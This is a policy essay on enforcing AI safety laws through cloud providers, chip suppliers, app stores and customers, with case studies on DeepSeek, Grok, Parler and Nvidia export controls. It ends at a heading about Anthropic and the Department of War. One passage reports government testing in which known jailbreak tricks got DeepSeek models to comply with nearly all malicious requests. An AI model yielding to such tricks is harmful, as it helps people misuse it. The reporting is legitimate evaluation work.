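A customer that runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common training format. At 40% utilisation, meaning the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed in practice, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ at which California's frontier law starts to apply. The provider does not need to know the utilisation exactly, since anything from 20% to 60% puts the total between these two thresholds.

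The estimate fails if the customer splits the work between providers, because each sees only its own part. Customers might also disguise training as something else, and Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem.

A provider can see much less of what the state laws cover. According to Heim and colleagues, without direct access to a customer's code and data, it cannot currently verify what data the customer trained on or whether they ran a particular safety test. A dangerous model and a harmless one of the same size could produce almost identical bills. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" services will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else, but this needs more research.

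For now, the regulator would therefore have to make the finding and the provider would act on it. Suppose a state attorney general finds that a developer failed to report a serious incident. A graduated response could have three steps:

- **Warning.** The attorney general sends the finding to the developer and its cloud provider. The provider tells the developer that it has 30 days to file the report.
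- **Limit.** If the developer misses the deadline, the provider refuses it additional chips and blocks new large training runs. The developer's existing products keep working.
- **Suspension.** The provider halts all of the developer's training, and in an emergency also stops running its models for the public.

At each step, the provider would restore normal service once the attorney general confirmed that the developer had filed the report. California's law does not require cloud providers to follow any part of this illustrative procedure, so today the attorney general could only ask them to, within the legal limits on official pressure.

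### Controls on running models

Most rules based on computing power count only the computing used for training. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that this misses a growing part of what makes models capable. A developer can make a model more capable after training by having it produce many answers and keeping the best, letting it reason for longer, or connecting it to tools. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the developer uses more computing on each answer.

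Ansari therefore looks at controls that could apply while a model is running, and rates 20 of them for readiness. For 15, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. The ratings are one person's judgment, though a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. They measure only whether the technology exists, not whether it would work well enough for a regulator.

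Ansari argues that the controls work only if the company running the model cooperates and the users have low or medium capability. None of them is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Anyone who retrains a model can also remove its built-in safeguards.

This is a serious problem for networked escalation, because a regulator recruits partners when a developer is not cooperating, and the developer often runs its own models. But controls outside the model can survive retraining. A cloud provider can put pressure on a developer by withdrawing the servers, without inspecting the model or its answers.

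Customers are also harder to identify when a model is running than when it is being trained. A training cluster is rented by a large, easily identified company, while a running model may receive huge numbers of small, automated requests. Monitoring those requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy. A regulator that only wants to put pressure on a developer can avoid most of these problems by acting on the developer's account rather than on its users.

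### American rules on cloud customers

The United States does not appear to have a general know-your-customer rule for cloud computing in force. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 that would have made American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The proposal would have done little to help a state attorney general because it did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers that use computing at frontier scale.

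Congress has considered narrower measures. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but is not yet law, would extend export controls to people who use controlled chips over the internet. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reports that the bill has made Chinese AI companies worry about losing access to Nvidia's most powerful processors, which suggests that even large developers take the prospect of a cloud cutoff seriously.

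The Commerce Department has meanwhile achieved part of the same goal by regulating chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre that they know will supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns and controls their customers, a know-your-customer duty that covers only part of the market.

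Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold, and at 40% utilisation they would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule covers clusters much smaller than those used to train frontier models. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese developer might still assemble a large amount of computing power from unconnected providers.

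The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. An operator that later starts serving such companies must first obtain a licence. One that was already serving them when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The US government cannot easily switch off chips in Malaysia, but it can threaten the operator's next purchase. Restricting chip supply works slowly, but the threat of it pushes cloud providers to control their customers' access to computing power, which they can cut off quickly.

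Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements as contestable, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule also gives a state regulator no information about whether an American developer has followed its safety framework, but it does show that a government can impose detailed duties on computing suppliers when it considers the matter important enough.

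### Chips and export licences

A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use for frontier AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which makes some developers less dependent on Nvidia, but TSMC makes most of those chips too.

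A concentrated market meets one of Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper, because a buyer that one supplier turns away has few alternatives. It also gives governments that control exports a lot of influence. The US government can refuse a licence or attach conditions to one. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chips and that the recipient has adequate security procedures. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also lists know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions.

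In principle, officials could add an AI safety condition, such as requiring the recipient to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. But export controls serve national security and foreign policy, and a safety condition would have to fit those purposes. The controls also do not apply when Nvidia sells chips to an American developer for use in Texas. The November rule exempts companies with American headquarters from its new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, if the exporter files certain reports. Export licensing is therefore most useful against the developers that California and the EU find hardest to reach, and least useful against those in San Francisco. The federal government also controls export licensing, and may not want to use it on a state's behalf.

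### Megaspeed and the limits of a refusal

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, suggests that a chip supplier's refusal to sell can be easy to get around. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers. If so, even a supplier as powerful as Nvidia could not enforce its own decision, because it did not control resale.

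Nvidia's earlier checks also look weak in McGuire's account. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a change of ownership. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. McGuire sees "a massive compliance failure" and thinks the case illustrates the risk of outsourcing export enforcement to private companies.

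Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators that the company's inquiries and site visits had found no evidence for the claims about Megaspeed, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). But he told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

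Investigators have not yet established how many chips went where, but the weakness exists whether or not Nvidia is guilty. A supplier that profits from each sale has a reason to accept a buyer's plausible explanation, and after the sale it relies on the buyer's honesty.

### Checking where chips are

Location checks are meant to fix part of this problem. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes them as a key proposal for strengthening export control enforcement.

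One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look closer only if somebody has copied its key. The test shows where the chip is, but not who is renting it or what they are running.

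The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. McGuire expects Congress to pass several export-control measures by the end of the year, and the chairs of two House committees have called for legislation by then.

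In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the bill's mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about his claim.

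Nvidia's later conduct partly supports him. Just before Huang's testimony, it said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its products so that the Commerce Department can audit them. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company is also seeking a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. Congress had not yet passed a law requiring either step. The timing suggests that publicity and the threat of legislation can lead even a very powerful supplier to help enforce rules, at least when its own reputation is at stake.

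Location checks would help a regulator enforce safety rules mainly by making it harder for a developer to evade a refusal to supply it with chips. The regulator would still need other ways to decide which developers should be refused.

### Parler and Microsoft

Cloud providers have cut off customers for misconduct before. In January 2021, Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol. Over the preceding weeks, AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence, and it said Parler had repeatedly failed to remove such posts. AWS announced the suspension on 9 January and carried it out late the following day, which took Parler offline.

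Parler sued on 11 January, accusing AWS of breaking their contract and conspiring with a competitor. Ten days later, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore service. She noted that Parler had not denied breaking AWS's terms. Parler returned on 15 February with a different host and revised rules for its users.

The cutoff was fast, and it kept Parler offline for about five weeks. Its effect on Parler's conduct is harder to judge, because Apple and Google had removed the company's app at almost the same time.

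Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly in 2025. On 6 August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft, which had said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, opened a new review. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but other services, including cybersecurity, continued.

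Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's content during the review. It relied on its own business records, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. This fits what Heim and colleagues say about visibility, since the provider could see consumption but needed journalists to learn its purpose. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to AWS. Microsoft may therefore have ended its own involvement without ending the surveillance.

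These cases show that a cloud provider can act within days and withdraw only some services, and that a court may initially let the decision stand. They are weaker evidence of what would happen with a large AI developer. Neither cutoff began with a regulator's formal finding. Parler was also a small customer, so AWS gave up little revenue, whereas a provider that dropped a leading AI developer could lose one of its largest contracts.

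However, a large developer might suffer more from a cutoff than Parler did. Parler needed ordinary servers, which many companies offer. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips in the right kind of data centre, and finding them would probably take much longer than five weeks. The provider would also lose more by cutting off such a developer than Parler's provider did.

### How developers can escape the pressure

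Some developers are their own cloud providers. Google, Meta and xAI run their models largely in their own data centres, and Google also designs its own chips. Heim and colleagues say the duties should cover internal providers too, so that a company cannot avoid them by declining to count itself as a customer. This could work for record keeping, since a regulator can audit records, but it is much less likely to work for enforcement, because Google Cloud is unlikely to suspend Google. The regulator would need the power to order a suspension itself, and its sanctions would then no longer be weak.

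Other developers rent from several suppliers. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, among others, and Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Suppose a developer divides its computing equally among four providers, and each has an independent 30% chance of acting on a regulator's request. There is a 76% chance that at least one acts, but less than a 1% chance that all four do. The developer would most likely lose a quarter or half of its computing, a serious but survivable loss, and the remaining providers would be glad to sell it more. A legal duty that binds every provider would change these odds much more than a better-argued request to one of them.

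Cloud providers and chip suppliers have less leverage over open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A cloud provider can still refuse to host the model, and the developer still needs computing power to train the next one. But no supplier can recall the copies, so any pressure has to come before publication.

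Suppliers also depend on revenue from developers. A provider that earns $2 billion a year in profit from a developer would have to give up that profit to help enforce a $1 million penalty against the developer. Many suppliers have also invested in the developers they serve, and developers have signed multi-year computing contracts. A state that asks for voluntary help should expect the most from the providers with the least business to lose, but those providers also have the least power over the developer.

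Suppliers object to enforcing AI rules on several grounds. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate that distribution to final customers is complex, and he has said he cannot answer for the companies to which his customers resell chips. Nvidia has argued since 2025 that building remote "kill switches" into chips would create a weakness for hackers to exploit. This is a reasonable objection to remote shutdown, but a much weaker one to a tool that only reports a chip's location. Cloud companies worry about cost, privacy and losing foreign customers to competitors with fewer checks. Not all of them oppose identity checks, however, and Microsoft proposed know-your-customer duties for AI computing in 2023.

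Heim and colleagues accept that duties on American providers alone could push AI development to countries with weaker oversight, and they say the scheme's success depends on several countries adopting it. This would take years. The lack of wider adoption is less of an obstacle for a state that wants to press an American developer over a missing report, since few companies would move their computing abroad to avoid filing one.

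Abrupt cutoffs can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Hospitals, banks and software companies build products on the leading models, and a suspension would stop those products along with the developer's own. Heim and colleagues warn that an attack on a widely used model could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide, and a sudden suspension could have much the same effect. Providers that know this will hesitate to suspend a developer, as will sensible regulators. A freeze on new training capacity is easier to justify because it leaves existing products running, while the developer falls further behind its competitors every month until it complies.

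## App stores

People usually get chatbot apps for their phones from Apple's App Store or the Google Play Store. Apple and Google therefore control one of an AI developer's main routes to the public, whereas cloud providers and chip suppliers control what the developer needs to build its models. Regulators and politicians have already asked Apple and Google to act against AI developers, with mixed results.

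### What the stores control

Apple and Google review new apps and updates against published rules on content, safety and privacy. If an app breaks the rules, the store can ask for changes, reject the next update or require a higher age rating, which lets parental controls block the app on a child's phone. It can also remove the app, in one country or everywhere. A store therefore has its own enforcement pyramid. Rejecting an update is a useful middle step because current users keep the app, but the developer cannot release a new version until it fixes the problem.

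Apple controls app distribution more tightly than Google does. Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, while iPhone owners in most countries have no easy alternative to Apple's. In the EU, the law now requires Apple to allow rival stores.

Removal stops new downloads, but copies already on people's phones usually keep working. The loss therefore builds up as users drift away and nobody replaces them. If an app has N users and a share c of them leaves each month, then after t months

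remaining users = N × (1 − c)ᵗ

If an app with 10 million users lost 10% of them a month, it would have 7.3 million after three months and 2.8 million after a year. The developer would lose less if people could switch to its website, which an app store does not control.

App stores also have little leverage over a developer that sells mainly to businesses. Those customers connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, which works whether or not the developer has a phone app. Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, could survive the removal of its app much more easily than a company whose only product is a phone app.

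DeepSeek's withdrawal from the Italian app stores in January 2025 did not end all access to the service. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found it still available on the web and to people who had already registered.

DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so people can run them without the app. People who run them on their own computers send no data to DeepSeek in China, so the published weights do not add to the privacy problem, but they do allow misuse. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, cites tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran on its own copies of the models. Using 17 well-known tricks for getting past safeguards, the testers got DeepSeek's models to comply with 94% to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models.

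### DeepSeek in Berlin

Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, tried to enlist Apple's and Google's app stores against DeepSeek in 2025. The company had no establishment in the EU, but it was subject to the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it offered its app in German, with a German description in both stores. According to BlnBDI's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025), a press release from Kamp's office, DeepSeek collects everything users type or upload, along with location and device information, and stores it in China.

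Under the GDPR, personal data must keep a European level of protection when a company transfers it abroad. The EU has not recognized China's protection as adequate, so a company that transfers data there must provide its own safeguards. Kamp concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that it provided them. She pointed out that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access companies' data and that users have no effective legal remedy in China.

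On 6 May 2025, Kamp asked DeepSeek to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its app from the German stores, but the company did not comply. The Edge Singapore reported that she decided against a fine because she could not enforce it in China. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, so in the terms of the earlier model, F was large but p was close to zero.

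On 27 June, Kamp sent notices to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms. She had coordinated with the commissioners of three other German states and informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the DSA in Germany. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted that a block would be new, since GDPR violations normally lead to fines.

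Article 16 of the DSA lets anyone report illegal content to a platform, which must then decide what to do. The notice can create a risk of liability, though it does not order the platform to remove anything. Platforms are normally not liable for illegal content that others upload, but they can lose this protection if they know about the content and do not act quickly. A notice establishes such knowledge only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That is much easier with an advertisement for a fake passport than with a dispute over international data transfers, so Apple and Google probably risked little by refusing.

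Neither Google nor Apple complied. Pulse-Z's *Deutsche Datenschutzbehörde vs. chinesische KI* (2025) quotes Google as saying, "We don't intend to remove the app," and reports that Kamp's office had heard nothing from Apple by August. The app was still in both German stores in late January 2026, according to Christakis and Raj.

In its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025*, BlnBDI announced that it would challenge the refusals under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires platforms to handle complaints about their decisions. If that failed, it could start a dispute settlement procedure under Article 21. But each store decides complaints against itself, and the settlement bodies cannot impose a binding outcome. BlnBDI could therefore use all three procedures and still not obtain an order that the stores had to obey.

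### The dispute over the notices

Théodore Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks Kamp accused DeepSeek of the wrong violation. She relied on Article 46, in the GDPR's chapter on transfers to other countries. The European Data Protection Board, a body of the EU's data protection authorities, has said in guidelines that this chapter does not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users in the EU. DeepSeek's users send their messages straight to its servers in China, with no European company in between. Christakis stresses that DeepSeek would still have other duties under the GDPR, such as having a legal basis for using the data and keeping it secure.

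Kamp has at least a partial answer. BlnBDI complains that DeepSeek passes the data to Chinese processors, organizations that handle data on DeepSeek's behalf. Under the board's guidelines, a foreign company subject to the GDPR can make a transfer by handing data to a separate organization outside the EU. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, until April 2025. If DeepSeek did something similar with German users' data, Article 46 could apply to that step, though not to the original collection.

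Christakis also objects to non-binding notices. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that they make Apple and Google judge complex privacy disputes. An app could also be blocked in one EU country and available in another without any authority having made a binding decision. He would have regulators use their GDPR powers if a company has an EU presence or cooperates. If a company has no EU presence and won't cooperate, he would allow a binding order to the stores under Article 9 of the DSA as a last resort, with a right of appeal.

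Kamp's office defends the notices as a pragmatic way to use several EU digital laws together against serious violations. They were quick and cheap, and the DSA's definition of illegal content is broad enough to cover information connected with an unlawful service. Article 9 of the DSA sets out what an order must contain, but an authority's power to issue one must come from another law. The GDPR's corrective powers are aimed at the organizations that process the data, and Apple does not process what people type into DeepSeek. A data protection commissioner might therefore need another authority, or new legislation, to follow Christakis's advice.

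Christakis is probably still right that a binding order would work better. Kamp's notices relied on a contested legal theory and left the decision to the stores. Removing the app would have angered the developer and encouraged other regulators to send Apple similar notices, while refusing had almost no consequences for Apple. An order would make removal the safer choice. Christakis would allow an order against an uncooperative company with no EU base, and DeepSeek looked much like one in 2025, so he and Kamp agree on more than their dispute suggests.

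### Why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got much further with DeepSeek without enlisting the stores. The app had launched in Korea on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy only in Chinese and English. The commission contacted the company by email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched globally. It suspended new downloads on 15 February at the commission's request, but existing users kept access.

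Over the next ten weeks, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, introduced age checks and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. In late March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean, and on 10 April it stopped sending new prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. The commission published its findings and corrections on 24 April. DeepSeek accepted the corrections, and on 28 April it reported its compliance and resumed downloads. The commission planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

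The commission's handling of DeepSeek was responsive regulation without a third-party enforcer. The commission began with dialogue, and DeepSeek could see what it had to do to have its app's suspension lifted. DeepSeek lost new users because of the suspension, but service for current users was not disrupted.

Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons why DeepSeek treated Korea differently from Europe. The Korean commission had a record of tough enforcement. In a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, it ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also makes foreign companies with a local business unit name that unit as their representative, which gives the regulator someone to hold responsible. Finally, Korea may have been a more valuable market to DeepSeek than any single European country.

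The rule on representatives cannot explain much of DeepSeek's early cooperation, because Korea strengthened it in April 2025, after DeepSeek had suspended downloads and appointed a representative. The other two explanations are easier to judge when compared with DeepSeek's dealings with European regulators.

| Regulator | What it wanted from DeepSeek in 2025 | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Information on what data it collected and why | Withdrew its app from the Italian stores, but denied that EU law applied |
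| South Korea | A suspension of downloads, then specific corrections | Complied and returned after about ten weeks |
| Greece | An EU representative | Appointed one within a week |
| Berlin | An end to unlawful transfers to China, or withdrawal of the app | Did not comply |

The Italian case suggests that the regulator's record did not make the difference. The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI made changes within weeks to get the ban lifted. In December 2024, the month before DeepSeek's app became popular, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. Few regulators had a tougher record with chatbots, yet DeepSeek told the Garante that EU law did not apply. The Korean commission's power to order the destruction of models was also less threatening than it sounds, because DeepSeek kept its models in China and had published copies for anyone to download.

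The cost of complying, C in the earlier model, fits the four cases better. Appointing a representative is cheap, and DeepSeek did it quickly once the Greek authority ordered it to. The Korean corrections took more work, but C was still much smaller than for Kamp's demand because the company did not have to stop storing data in China. Kamp's demand could have meant rebuilding the service around servers outside China, a large project for a company that reportedly had fewer than 200 employees.

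The Italian case does not fit perfectly, since answering questions takes little effort, but the Garante banned the service two days after first writing to the company. By then DeepSeek had given up the Italian stores and had less reason to negotiate. The Korean commission's record and the size of the market may also have helped. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that a regulator with little power over a foreign developer should start with specific demands the developer can realistically meet.

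### Apple and Grok

Apple put pressure on a major AI developer, xAI, in January 2026, although the public did not learn the details until later. xAI is Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Around the new year, X users began asking Grok to alter photos of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

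On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. The same day, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján published a letter asking Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their stores. They noted that the companies had acted quickly months earlier, when the Trump administration objected to apps that let people report sightings of immigration officers. The senators belonged to the minority party and could not order the stores to act, so their letter worked mainly through publicity.

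Neither store removed the apps. Apple did press for changes in private, though some critics concluded that it had done nothing. In a letter to the senators, which NBC News reported on in April, Apple said it had found that X and Grok both broke its rules and had asked for a plan to improve content moderation. When the company submitted new versions, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update, warned that it could remove the app, and approved a later version after further changes.

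These steps closely follow the enforcement pyramid, including de-escalation once Apple was satisfied. Apple also distinguished between two apps from the same owner, giving the owner credit for what it had already fixed. But the account comes from Apple, which had an interest in showing the senators that it had acted, and outsiders could not check its decisions at the time.

It is hard to tell how much Apple achieved, because governments were also putting pressure on X and xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI on 14 January. The same day, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on the network to edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Apple's threat probably mattered most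 for the separate Grok app, because that was the version Apple had refused to approve.

Apple's review may have reduced the harm, but it did not end it. Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced its restrictions, using photos of themselves and colleagues and often telling the chatbot that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Those tests may have come before Apple approved the final version, but NBC News still found dozens of sexualised AI images and videos of real people on X in the month before its April report.

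### Nudify apps and Talkie

The stores have been stricter with smaller developers. "Nudify" apps use AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear naked. Google's rules explicitly ban apps that claim to undress people, and Apple's ban overtly sexual material. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported finding 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple then removed 28 of them and warned other developers that their apps could also be removed, while Google suspended several.

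The stores had approved these apps, and an outside group with a small staff had to find them. This was a failure of detection more than of power. Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper include detecting misconduct at reasonable cost, which must have been possible here, since the watchdog could find the apps by searching the stores. A regulator might get better results by sending the stores a well-documented list of such apps than by asking them to look harder.

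The Tech Transparency Project also reported that the apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, citing estimates from the analytics company AppMagic. Apple and Google usually take 15% to 30% of what users pay through their stores, so their combined share would have been roughly $18 million to $35 million. Apple alone had revenue of about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, or about $47 million an hour. The commissions embarrass the stores, but they are too small to explain why the apps stayed up, and weak review is a more likely reason.

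The 2026 removals also included Talkie, the Chinese developer MiniMax's app for chatting with AI characters. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025. A store can therefore threaten a substantial part of a company's income even when the company is much larger than the typical nudify developer. MiniMax also sells a video generator and access to its models, so it is less exposed than a company with a single app.

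### What predicts whether a store will act

These cases differ most clearly in whether the app broke an obvious store rule. Nudify apps did, and Apple decided that Grok did too. Kamp asked the stores to accept a disputed reading of the GDPR, and they declined.

| App | Breach of store rules | Legal risk to the store | Developer | Store's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify apps | Clear | Moderate | Mostly small | Removed or suspended many |
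| Telegram | Clear | High | Very large | Removed it briefly |
| Grok | Clear, according to Apple | High | Very large | Apple rejected an update and threatened removal |
| DeepSeek in Germany | Disputed | Low | Large | Refused to act |

(The assessments of legal risk are rough judgments.)

App stores can remove even large apps. Apple removed the messaging service Telegram for 40 minutes on 3 August 2026 after child sexual abuse material was discovered, according to *Telegram kurzzeitig aus dem App Store verbannt* (Mel, 2026). American law shields platforms from many lawsuits over other people's content, but not from federal criminal law, so a store has strong reasons to act fast on such material. It can also recognise the violation without a detailed legal examination.

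A developer's size still seems to affect how a store treats it. Apple removed small developers' apps after one report, but negotiated privately with xAI while millions of people kept using Grok. Removing a popular app angers its users and invites retaliation. X and xAI had already sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT, and a removal would have given them another grievance. A better reason for patience with large developers is that they can usually fix a problem without withdrawing the whole product, whereas a nudify app has little left once its developer removes the feature that breaks the rules.

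Publicity probably helped in the nudify and Grok cases, where the stores acted during intense news coverage. Kamp's notices also made international news, including Bloomberg Tax's *Apple, Google Told DeepSeek App Is Illegal in Germany* (2025) on the day she sent them, but neither store acted. Publicity may work better when the harm is easy to understand and the store's own rules already forbid it.

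App stores can enforce a clear legal requirement even against a long list of apps. In August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, telling developers they lacked the necessary licences. China could threaten Apple's business directly, whereas Kamp could not. The danger is that a government can use the same power to suppress apps for political reasons.

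Neither store requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so a developer that breaks California's frontier law does not obviously break the stores' rules. But Apple does require apps to comply with the law wherever they are available. If California's attorney general wanted Apple's help, it would be best to get a court judgment first, so that Apple would not have to decide whether the developer had broken the law. Apple could then reject the app's next update until the developer filed the missing report, which would pressure the developer without taking the app away from its users.

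## Business and government customers

Businesses and governments pay AI developers to use their models, and they can stop paying. For a developer like Anthropic, losing its business customers would hurt far more than losing its place in an app store. In 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tried to turn Anthropic's customers against it because it wanted the company to give up two safety limits. Since the department is a state agency that opposed these limits and one of the world's most powerful buyers, the dispute is good evidence of how strong customer pressure can be, but not of whether a weak regulator could use it to enforce safety rules.

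### How buyers apply pressure

Before signing a contract, a buyer can require every seller to meet a purchasing standard. The standard might include a published safety framework or a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. The contract can also let the buyer audit the developer by inspecting its records or having experts test the model. Audits could reveal what a cloud provider usually cannot see, such as whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

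Many buyers never deal with the developer directly. A bank, for example, may buy software from a company that gets its AI model through a cloud provider. The bank can still use what lawyers call a flow-down clause, which requires the software company to put the same terms in its contract with the cloud provider, and so on down the chain to the developer.

If the developer breaks the terms, the buyer can suspend its use of the model or switch to a competitor. Some federal contracts set out these steps in advance. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". A vendor that violates them gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it doesn't fix the problem and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays to remove the model. This is a small enforcement pyramid, though its purpose is political neutrality rather than preventing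 catastrophes.

A buyer's power over a developer depends on how much revenue it brings in, how easily it can change models and whether other buyers join it. Suppose fixing a safety problem would cost a developer $100 million, and each of its 20 large customers brings in $75 million a year in profit. If only one customer threatens to leave for a year, the developer will let it go, but if two do, it will fix the problem because it stands to lose $150 million.

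Switching costs each customer money, and a customer that leaves on its own pays that cost without changing the developer's conduct. A regulator could help by publishing a formal finding, which would give all the customers the same reason to act at the same time. Customers that compete with each other risk breaking competition law if they agree on a boycott. The developer may also replace them quickly if it has more demand than computing power, because it can sell the freed capacity to someone else.

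Most companies seem to stay with their AI vendor. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in 2025. Only 11% had changed vendors in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor. Some probably stayed because they were satisfied, but a company that switches also has to rewrite its instructions to the model, test everything again and often get new security approvals.

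### Anthropic and the Department of War

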